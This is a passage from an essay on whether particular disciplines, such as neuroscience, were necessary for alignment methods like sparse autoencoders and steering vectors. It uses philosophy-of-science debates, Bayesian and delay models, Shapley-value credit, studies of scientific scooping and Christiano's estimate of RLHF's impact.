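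If two assassins shoot a dictator and either bullet would have killed him, his death is overdetermined. Neither shot was necessary, but he would have lived if nobody had fired. The two groups that posted nested autoencoders in December 2024 were in much the same position, since the method would have been published even if only one of them had worked on it.

If physicists and statisticians find the same method separately, neither discipline was necessary to find it. Employers could wrongly conclude that they can do without both. A laboratory that stopped hiring physicists because statisticians could do the work, and statisticians because physicists could, would have nobody left to do it.

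### Four claims about what a discipline did

People who say that alignment "needed" neuroscience, or any other discipline, may mean several different things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not weaken the others.

People who say a discipline was necessary may mean that the field needed its results. To test this, we have to trace what the discoverers had read and which tools they used. One complete route to the discovery that did not use those results is enough to refute the claim.

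A different claim is that someone trained in the discipline had to be working on the problem. A team of outsiders who found the method after reading the discipline's papers would refute this claim, even if those papers were indispensable. The evidence has to cover the training of everyone who supplied an essential step, including supervisors and people who commented on drafts. The claim about training can be true even when the claim about results is false. For example, a physicist might bring the habit of first studying a drastically simplified version of a system, but use no result from physics.

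The discipline may only have made the discovery earlier. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a method in December and other people would have found it the following June. Then neuroscience was necessary to have the method by May, but not by July. People who disagree about whether it was "necessary" or "merely faster" may only have different dates in mind. A team that later succeeds without the discipline doesn't refute the claim that the discipline made the discovery earlier.

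Finally, the discipline may have improved the result, for example by suggesting a more careful test. We can test this by comparing versions of the method developed with and without the discipline, but the comparison is fair only if the groups had similar resources. Anthropic's team got more out of the MLP layers than Cunningham's team did, but it also used far more training data, so we can't attribute the difference to anyone's degree.

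### Could the field have gone another way?

The argument about routes concerns how people could have reached a given method. Historians and philosophers of science also disagree about whether the result itself was inevitable. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether, if our results are correct, any other successful investigation of the same subject would have to reach them. He deliberately left the question open.

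In *State of the field*, the philosopher Katherina Kinzel surveys the debate over whether successful science had to reach the results it did. Inevitabilists think it had to. The physicist Steven Weinberg, for example, believed that physicists would eventually arrive at the same final theory from any cultural starting point. Contingentists think that a different science could have been equally successful. Andrew Pickering, for instance, argued that a flourishing high-energy physics could have developed without quarks. Hacking put himself at 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist).

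Multiple discoveries look like good evidence for the inevitabilists. As Kinzel reports, the historian Gregory Radick proposed that a conclusion is more likely to have been inevitable if many independent paths led to it. He applied this test to one of the most famous multiples, the rediscovery of Mendel's laws in 1900. The three botanists shared influences, and all of them had known of Mendel's work earlier in their research. Their announced conclusions also only partly matched Mendel's. Radick has since argued, in *Disputed Inheritance*, that biology need not have put Mendelian genes at its center.

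Contingentists can explain multiples without appealing to inevitability. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that researchers who work independently of each other can still share their field's existing beliefs. If they start from the same background, it isn't surprising that they reach the same result, and other results may be just as good. The essay's conclusion that multiples favor neither side is right when the discoverers share nearly all of their background, but too strong as a general rule. Takakazu Seki and Jacob Bernoulli worked in largely separate mathematical traditions, so a common background is a poor explanation for their agreement.

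Inevitabilists tell contingentists to "put up or shut up" by producing a rival science that works. Contingentists reply that this would take a whole scientific community. Historians have tried to get around the difficulty by reconstructing rivals that scientists once took seriously, such as the phlogiston theory of burning. The philosopher Steven French objects that if a rival was never worked out, we can't tell what would have become of it, and if it was, scientists presumably had good reasons to drop it.

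Hacking uses the speed of light to question whether any serious investigation would inevitably have found the correct value, about 186,000 miles per second. Ole Rømer's seventeenth-century work was serious, but the early calculations gave about 140,000. An inevitabilist can answer that Rømer would have got our value with our instruments and no mistakes. That is true, but it is close to saying that anyone who does exactly what we did will find what we found.

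People can easily make the same mistake about alignment. Any competent group with *Toy Models of Superposition*, the December 2022 report and enough computing power would probably have trained sparse autoencoders on language models by the end of 2023, but those conditions already include most of the discovery.

Much of the disagreement shrinks once we specify which period each claim is about. The historian Peter Bowler imagined what would have happened if Darwin had never written *On the Origin of Species*. By Kinzel's account, he argued in 2008 that biologists of the late nineteenth century would have had no theory of natural selection and would have favored theories in which evolution moves toward a fixed goal. *Darwin Deleted* (Bowler, 2013) develops the scenario at length. According to *New Scientist*'s review, the book concludes that we would probably have ended up in much the same place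 today, and that Darwin mattered mainly for timing. Both claims can be true because they are about different periods. Wallace is a problem for the first claim, because he had written down the theory of natural selection by 1858. Bowler's case is more convincing about which theory would have won than about which theories anyone would have thought of.

Aylward, in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, argues that nobody has to be a contingentist or an inevitabilist about science as a whole. This is sensible advice for alignment, where steering may have been easy to reach by many routes and sparse autoencoders by only a few. Contingentists are also right that, without a certain discipline, the field might have solved the same problem with another method that worked just as well, a possibility the argument from routes leaves out. A discipline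 can therefore be necessary for sparse autoencoders but not for understanding language models, and a funder would usually care more about understanding the models.

### How much a doubtful record can settle

We rarely know that someone made a discovery without drawing on a particular discipline. We know only that we found no sign of it in the papers, CVs and acknowledgments we could find. We can use Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability given new evidence, to work out how much this matters.

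Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that neuroscience was and wasn't necessary for some method. If it wasn't necessary, there is a 40% chance that we would find a group that seems to have managed without it. (The chance is well below 100% because every group may have used neuroscience anyway, or the others may have given up.) If neuroscience was necessary, no such group can exist, but a group might look like one because of a gap in the record or a connection that nobody mentioned. Say that this happens 10% of the time. If we do find such a group, the probability that neuroscience was necessary is

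$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40} = 0.20$$

That is a substantial drop from 0.5. But if the record is so poor that the false appearance would arise 35% of the time, the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.35}{0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.47$$

and we have learned almost nothing. With a perfect record, the false appearance would never arise, the probability would fall to zero, and we would be back at the valid argument.

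These percentages are invented, but relying on authors' affiliations, for example, would raise the error rate. Someone who judged the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders that way could easily overlook Sharkey's training in neuroscience.

A second group that also seems to have managed without neuroscience would lower the 20% to about 6%, if any errors in the two records would have separate causes. If the same unmentioned adviser had helped both groups, the second group would add no support. Searching more groups creates more chances for a mistake. If neuroscience really was necessary, and each of ten groups has a separate 10% chance of wrongly looking free of it, the chance that at least one will is 65%.

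Finding no such group is weak evidence that neuroscience was necessary. With the 10% error rate, it would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%, because there would often be no such group even if neuroscience wasn't necessary.

### The four alignment cases compared

Neuroscience is the best discipline to test in the alignment cases because the people involved mention it as an influence more often than any other discipline. The table lists each case's grade of independence, then covers the four claims one by one.

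| Case | Independence | Were its results needed? | Was someone trained in it needed? | Did it make the discovery earlier? | Did it make the result better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Parallel work from a shared source at best | Open | Open | Plausibly | Unclear |
| Steering vectors (Turner's team and Harvard) | Probably parallel work from a shared source | Probably not | Very probably not | No sign of it | Perhaps, through later tests |
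| Nested autoencoders | Parallel work from a shared source | Not for the nesting itself | Probably not | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Inoculation prompting | Probably parallel work from a shared source, with contact before publication | Probably not | Probably not | No sign of it | No sign of it |

None of the cases reached the highest grade, but they can still help show whether neuroscience was necessary. When two groups share a source, we can't show that the source was unnecessary, but we can still show that neuroscience was unnecessary if the source came from outside it. Both groups behind nested autoencoders started from a machine learning paper by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues. We therefore can't tell whether the field needed that paper, but we have some evidence that the nesting step didn't need a neuroscientist. This evidence doesn't cover the ordinary sparse autoencoder on which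 the nested version is built. If we count from 2021 instead of 2024, all the doubts about that earlier method also apply to nested autoencoders.

The answers for nested autoencoders and inoculation prompting also rest more on what the methods contain than on what we know about the researchers. An English sentence that asks a model to cheat doesn't depend on knowledge of the brain. This evidence is useful when CVs are missing, but a method that is simple to describe can still have been hard to think of, and a person's training may have helped them think of it.

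The strongest case for outside training comes from sparse autoencoders. Yun's group, Conjecture and, with some doubt, Anthropic each applied sparse coding to the inner layers of language models between 2021 and 2023 without simply building on one another's published method. Each group included someone with a background in neuroscience. Machine learning researchers had used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings by 2018, and language models with many layers were easy to get soon afterwards, but the people who made the connection mostly knew sparse coding from studying brains. If only one in five teams working on such problems had included someone with that background, all three groups would have one by chance less than 1% of the time.

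That figure overstates the evidence. If half of the teams had included such a person, the chance would be about 13%, and interpretability attracts people interested in brains. The three groups were also not independent, since Bricken worked with Olshausen, who belonged to Yun's group, and commented on Conjecture's draft. Until *Toy Models* appeared, machine learning researchers also had little reason to take the step. The evidence is weaker for the claim that nobody else would have recognized the problem than for the more modest claim that people who already knew sparse coding well recognized it sooner.

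Steering provides the strongest evidence that machine learning expertise alone can be enough to discover an alignment method. No essential step in the work of Subramani's group, Turner's team or the Harvard team seems to have come from a neuroscientist, and they built their methods from ordinary parts of machine learning. Zou's team, which did draw on neuroscience, came later. This conclusion is also fairly unlikely to be wrong, because there are several groups, their backgrounds are partly known, and the method is simple enough to check for borrowed ideas.

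This is evidence that machine learning expertise was sufficient for steering, given what the field already knew, but not that it was necessary. Every group in all four cases had that expertise, so we can't tell from these cases what people without it could have done. That includes Chris Olah, who has no undergraduate degree but had trained by working in machine learning for years before *Toy Models*.

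## How to estimate what each group or discipline added

A group or discipline that wasn't necessary may still have saved the field a lot of time. The natural measure of this is how much later the method would have appeared without that contributor. Nobody can observe this delay directly, but a simple model shows how it depends on who else was working on the problem.

### How much later the method would have come

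Suppose several groups are looking for a method, and each has a constant chance per month of finding it, whatever the others do. Economists have used models like this since the 1970s to study patent races. If group $i$ finds the method at a rate of $r_i$ per year, the average wait in years until somebody finds it is

$$T = \frac{1}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}$$

If three groups each have a discovery rate of 0.5 a year, their combined rate is 1.5 a year and the average wait for a discovery is 8 months. Without one group the average wait is 12 months, and without two it is 24.

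Removing one group therefore delays the discovery by 4 months. If two of the groups came from the same discipline, removing that discipline delays it by 16 months, twice the sum of the two groups' separate delays. Removing the groups one at a time understates what they contribute together, because each covers for the other's absence.

The estimate of 16 months saved assumes that without the discipline, its members would not have worked on the problem. But they might have studied something else and worked on the problem anyway. If the two groups had then searched at half their rate, the total rate would have been 1 a year and the wait 12 months, so the discipline would have saved only 4 months. The estimate depends heavily on what people would have done instead, and almost nobody records that. Sharkey guessed that the December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders saved between 0.1 and 4 months.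 That fortyfold range seems about right for estimates of this kind.

### When one source speeds everyone up

The groups' rates often rise together because they all read the same paper. Suppose that each of the three groups would find the method at a rate of only 0.05 a year until a paper poses the problem, after which each rate jumps to 0.5. The average wait is 8 months with the paper and 80 months without it, so the paper saves 72 months, while each group still saves only 4. Someone who saw only how quickly the groups found the method would conclude that it was about to appear anyway, but that was true only once the paper existed.

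The figure of 72 months is too high if somebody else would have posed the problem. Say that this would happen at a rate of 0.5 a year. The average wait without the original paper is then

$$\frac{1}{0.15 + 0.5} + \frac{0.5}{0.65} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 2.05 \text{ years}$$

The first term is the wait until a group finds the method unaided or someone poses the problem. The second adds 8 months in the 77% of cases where the problem is posed first. The total is about 25 months, so the paper saved about 17 months. To credit a shared source fairly, we have to estimate how soon a substitute would have appeared.

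A group's rate can also depend on its rivals. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that in Hill and Stein's research on protein structures, scientists in the most competitive races deposited their findings two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and did significantly worse work. If competition makes people hurry, removing one group also slows the others, so the delay is longer than the formula gives.

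### Why the gap between two papers misleads

If a second paper appears three weeks after the first, the first may have saved three weeks. The model gives this idea some support. Once one of the three groups has published, the other two would need another 12 months on average if they carried on as if it hadn't. Each group comes first a third of the time, so its average saving is a third of 12 months, which matches the 4 months we calculated earlier.

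But individual gaps vary widely. Even when the average is 12 months, about 8% of gaps are shorter than one month. People also notice short gaps more than long ones. If we collect only pairs of papers that appeared within three months of each other, their average gap will be about 1.4 months when the true average is 12 months, and about 1.5 months when it is 24. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the average delay from such a collection.

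The size of the gap also depends on which dates we use. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes two teams that solved the structure of the same pair of bound proteins. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team deposited its structure in a database on 27 March 2013, and the Leiden team did so a week later. The database released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden structure in August. Leiden was therefore seven months ahead by data collection, one week behind by deposit and two months behind by release. The one-week gap is the best guide to how much longer the world would have waited for the structure without the Irvine team.

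The first team's publication also changes what the second team does. Hill and Stein found that teams who lost the race to solve a protein structure before depositing their own work took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams who lost afterwards. Many added more structures or wrote more about what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. The time gap between the two teams then partly reflects the second team's change of plan.

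### Dividing the credit into shares

Delay is a good measure for one contributor at a time, but adding up the delays for several contributors doesn't give a useful total. Simple counterfactual credit has the same problem. If any one of three groups would have been enough to produce a method, each gets zero credit, even though the method wouldn't exist if all three had been absent.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes this complaint about Newton and Leibniz and recommends a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the contributors entering a room one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever becomes possible when they enter. We repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

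$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(P_i \text{ and } i) - v(P_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is contributor $i$'s share, $P_i$ is the set of people who entered before $i$, and $v$ is the value a set of people can produce. If three discoverers are interchangeable, whoever enters first produces the method and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. By the same reasoning, Newton and Leibniz get half each.

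Suppose there is one indispensable source and two followers, A and B, either of whom could have turned the source into a method. The method appears as soon as the source and one follower are both present.

| Order of entry | Who completes the method |
|---|---|
| Source, A, B | A |
| Source, B, A | B |
| A, source, B | Source |
| B, source, A | Source |
| A, B, source | Source |
| B, A, source | Source |

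The source gets 2/3 of the credit, and each follower gets 1/6. Sempere gives the same split for a charity with one job and two equally good applicants. The source gets no credit only when it enters first, so with ten followers it gets 10/11, and each follower gets less than 1%. When many groups make the same discovery after reading the same paper, most of the credit therefore goes to that paper and rather little to any one group.

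Sempere defends the rule partly on grounds of fairness. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, nobody can gain by arranging to come last, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. A few conditions like these uniquely determine the Shapley value.

The other argument is about incentives. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units because it would have failed without them, and 15 looks better than 10. But the two separate projects are worth 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 units for the joint project, so both would choose the separate ones.

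The argument fails once Bob has committed his money to the joint project. Alice can then add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going her own way, but her Shapley value is still higher if she goes her own way. Choosing by Shapley value can also draw people into crowded work. Suppose a research group can pursue a method worth 3 units that another group will almost certainly find anyway, or one worth 1 unit that nobody else will attempt. Its Shapley value is 1.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, so the rule favors duplicating the other group's work. Shapley values are better for dividing credit for past work than for deciding what to work on next.

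### Who counts, and what counts as value

Shapley shares depend on how we divide people into contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If we count the government as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If we count the same government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000.

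Research credit has the same weakness. If we count the two followers in the table as one team, that team becomes as indispensable as the source, and the followers' joint share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If we instead split the source into a theory and a tool, both necessary, each gets 5/12 and each follower's share falls to 1/12. It is also unclear where to stop adding contributors. The people who invented calculus and the engineers who designed the computer chips were arguably indispensable too, and each one we add reduces everyone else's share. A sensible limit is to leave out whatever was already routine in the field when the work began, as with the test for necessary disciplines.

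The other choice is what $v$ measures. If it only measures whether the method exists by 2040, a group that saved the field five years may get no credit, so months saved are usually a better measure. Take the three groups with rates of 0.5 again, and suppose that if none of them existed, an outsider would need 36 months on average. One group saves 12 months, two save 24 and all three save 28. The Shapley value gives each group a third of 28, or about 9.3 months. That is a correct measure of the group's share of the total saving, and 4 months is a correct measure of how late the method would be if only that group were missing.

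We could treat disciplines as the contributors in the same way. But we need a value for every combination of contributors, and we can observe only the one that occurred. Three contributors have eight possible combinations, and twenty have over a million. We have to guess the values of all the rest, so we probably can't justify a share more precise than "most", "about half" or "a little".

### How scientists actually treat the team that comes second

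Hill and Stein used the protein database to test whether the first team to publish gets all the credit, as scientists often suggest. A new structure in the database usually stays hidden from rivals for two to six months, until publication. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either becomes public, each team has finished its work without seeing the other's structure. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

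The losing paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's combined citations. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journals, the citation gap shrank to 4%, so most of it came through the journal. Winning wasn't random, so better teams could have won more often and been cited more for other reasons. But Hill and Stein found the outcomes very hard to predict from the teams' characteristics, and adjusted for those they could observe.

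Two teams that have both finished are interchangeable, so the Shapley value would give each half the credit. The observed split of 56 to 44 is surprisingly close to that, but reputation distorts it. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the obscure laboratory won, it got only 46%. Losing a race also reduced citations to a scientist's later work by 20%, and by 34% for novices.

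Researchers overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the harm it does. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the real figure was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations. Someone who believes this will rush, or will avoid a problem that others might be working on.

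The penalty for publishing second may differ between fields. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper can look redundant, whereas two papers about an alignment method usually test different models in different ways. Orzel reports in *Today in “AMO Physics Is Way More Pleasant Than Biology”* that two or three cold-atom physics groups often publish essentially the same result within a few months of each other, all in leading journals.

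Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty. In *PLOS Biology*, the editorial *The importance of being second* (2018) gave authors six months after a rival's paper to submit their own. A later announcement, also titled *The importance of being second*, extended the policy to all six PLOS journals that select for novelty. The current terms, in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, also protect authors from any rival paper that appears after they submit. Authors must cite and discuss the rival paper.

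The main machine learning conferences, where many alignment papers appear, have similar rules. NeurIPS 2026 tells reviewers not to reject a submission because of a comparison with work that went online after 1 March. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as earlier work whatever its date, and submissions that are very similar to recent papers get extra scrutiny for plagiarism. ICLR 2026 uses a two-month window and doesn't require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints. These rules protect authors who didn't know they had a rival, but they also make reference lists less useful as evidence of who knew what, because authors have less reason to cite a rival they did know about.

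### What the second paper adds

In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide a claim to priority into disclosure, when a discovery becomes public, and validation, when other scientists judge whether it is correct and important. A second paper reporting the same discovery adds little to disclosure but can add a lot to validation. A group that gets no credit for being first may still have helped others rely on the discovery sooner.

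The *PLOS Biology* editors argue that accidental replication is even better than a planned replication study. It costs nothing extra, because the second team has already done the work, and that team wasn't trying to confirm anyone's result. *Sometimes you’re the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) describes an example from both sides. Jacob Corn's laboratory had spent almost a year finding that some guide molecules used in CRISPR gene editing set off an immune response in cells. In February 2018, two days after emailing the figures to a journal, Corn learned that Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory had published the same conclusion. Corn submitted the paper three days later without adding any experiments, so that the confirmation would stay accidental. The laboratories had used different cells and different guide molecules, which showed that the effect wasn't peculiar to one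 setup. Kim was pleased, and expected the second paper to bring more attention to the first.

A replication is stronger evidence when the two teams are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose 70% of first reports are right, and a second team gets the same result 90% of the time when the first report is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the report is right from 70% to 95%. But if both teams use the same flawed method, and the second team therefore repeats a wrong result 60% of the time instead of 10%, agreement raises the probability to only 78%.

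The two sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 used the same method, but many of their tests were different, so each added results the other lacked. According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, only Cunningham's team measured how many features they had to alter to change the model's behavior on a task, and looked for connections between features in different layers, which Anthropic couldn't do with a one-layer model. Only Anthropic's team traced how features work together from one word to the next. For example, one feature responded to text in capitals and made an underscore more likely, while another responded to underscores and made capitals more likely. Together they help the model write names such as MAX_VALUE, which are common in code.

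The September paper probably also sped up uptake, because its team used models that anyone could download, but this effect hasn't been measured. Kim's hope of extra attention is also only an expectation. Nobody seems to have estimated how much sooner people adopt an alignment method when two groups announce it instead of one.

### One researcher's estimate of his own effect

Researchers seldom estimate in public what would have happened without their work. One exception is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Some people who worry about AI risk think this work did harm by making AI more profitable.

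Christiano thinks that others would certainly have developed RLHF eventually, and that doing it early let researchers start on harder alignment problems. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

One commenter thought the effect was far larger, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter also denied that RLHF was bound to appear when it did. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no other leading laboratory had built its own RLHF system.

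Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more: ChatGPT was designed for conversation, far more people could easily use it, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He added that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The commenter objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had argued that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI. The commenter is right, because this is the problem of shared sources again, and what a close colleague would have done is weak evidence of what would have happened without Christiano. A team at an organization he hadn't influenced would be better evidence.

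They also looked for a natural experiment. The commenter suggested that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, showed what happens when a company doesn't use RLHF. But another commenter had only guessed at how Microsoft trained it, and a third person thought Microsoft had done the alternative badly. OpenAI had released one model trained without RLHF and a successor trained with it, but it may have changed other things at the same time.

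The disagreement shrank once they put numbers on it. The commenter was counting $200 to $500 billion of AI investment a year, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5% of it, and Christiano accepted that. He estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimated 8 to 16. Both guesses cover the whole product, of which RLHF was one part. Christiano had first objected that such large effects, added up over every important event, would far exceed the total. He then corrected himself, because independent effects partly cancel. A hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would typically move the total by only about $100 billion.

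Another reader argued that if people would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of any work in most of science and engineering. This is why delay is worth measuring. Christiano knew things about OpenAI's plans that outsiders didn't, but he also had an obvious interest in the answer. Dated research plans from laboratories with no connection to him would be better evidence than either side's estimate.

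### Does one team's restraint slow a field?

Stopping one team can delay a discovery without preventing it. In the delay model, preventing a discovery requires all three equal groups to stop, but the average wait rises from 8 months to 12 when just one does. The reader who took the sparse autoencoder papers as proof that no one team is critical confused delay with prevention when concluding that slowing research down requires stopping every team.

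Losing one group causes less delay in a crowded field. If ten equal groups share the same total rate, the loss of one adds less than a month. Losing the leader causes much more delay when the groups are unequal. Suppose one has a rate of 1 a year and the other two have 0.25 each. The average wait is still 8 months, but it rises to 24 months without the leader. A team matters even more if its papers give the others problems to work on, as Anthropic's did for sparse autoencoders, because the others also slow down when it doesn't publish. When several teams hold back, the total delay is longer than the sum of the delays each would cause alone, as in the earlier example, where losing one team added 4 months and losing two added 16.

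We can't tell from the model how the other teams would respond. They might work harder or hire the people who stopped. To cancel the loss of one group in three, the remaining two would have to raise their rates by 50%. They could also slow down, since the protein researchers worked faster when they had more competition.

A simpler objection is that duplicates show a team was replaceable only for the discoveries that were duplicated, which are a small minority wherever anyone has kept good records. If the team stops working, the field also goes without the discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

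The argument is strongest where a result is easy to copy and one copy does all the damage. Sempere imagines ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it when doing so is harmful. If the other nine will do it regardless, one person's refusal prevents nothing. By the simple counterfactual, none of the ten is to blame, while by the Shapley value each is responsible for a tenth of the damage. The Shapley value is a fairer way to assign blame, but preventing the harm would still require all ten to agree not to release the model.

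Researchers who argue that others would have done the work anyway have to apply that argument to the benefits as well as the harms. If a rival would have published a month later, the team brought both forward by a month. The commenter who challenged Christiano recalled defenders of RLHF research arguing earlier that it might well not have happened without them. Anyone who says that when discussing the benefits can't also call the work inevitable when the risks come up. They could still argue that an early start helped safety research much more than commercial AI, but they would need separate evidence for that.
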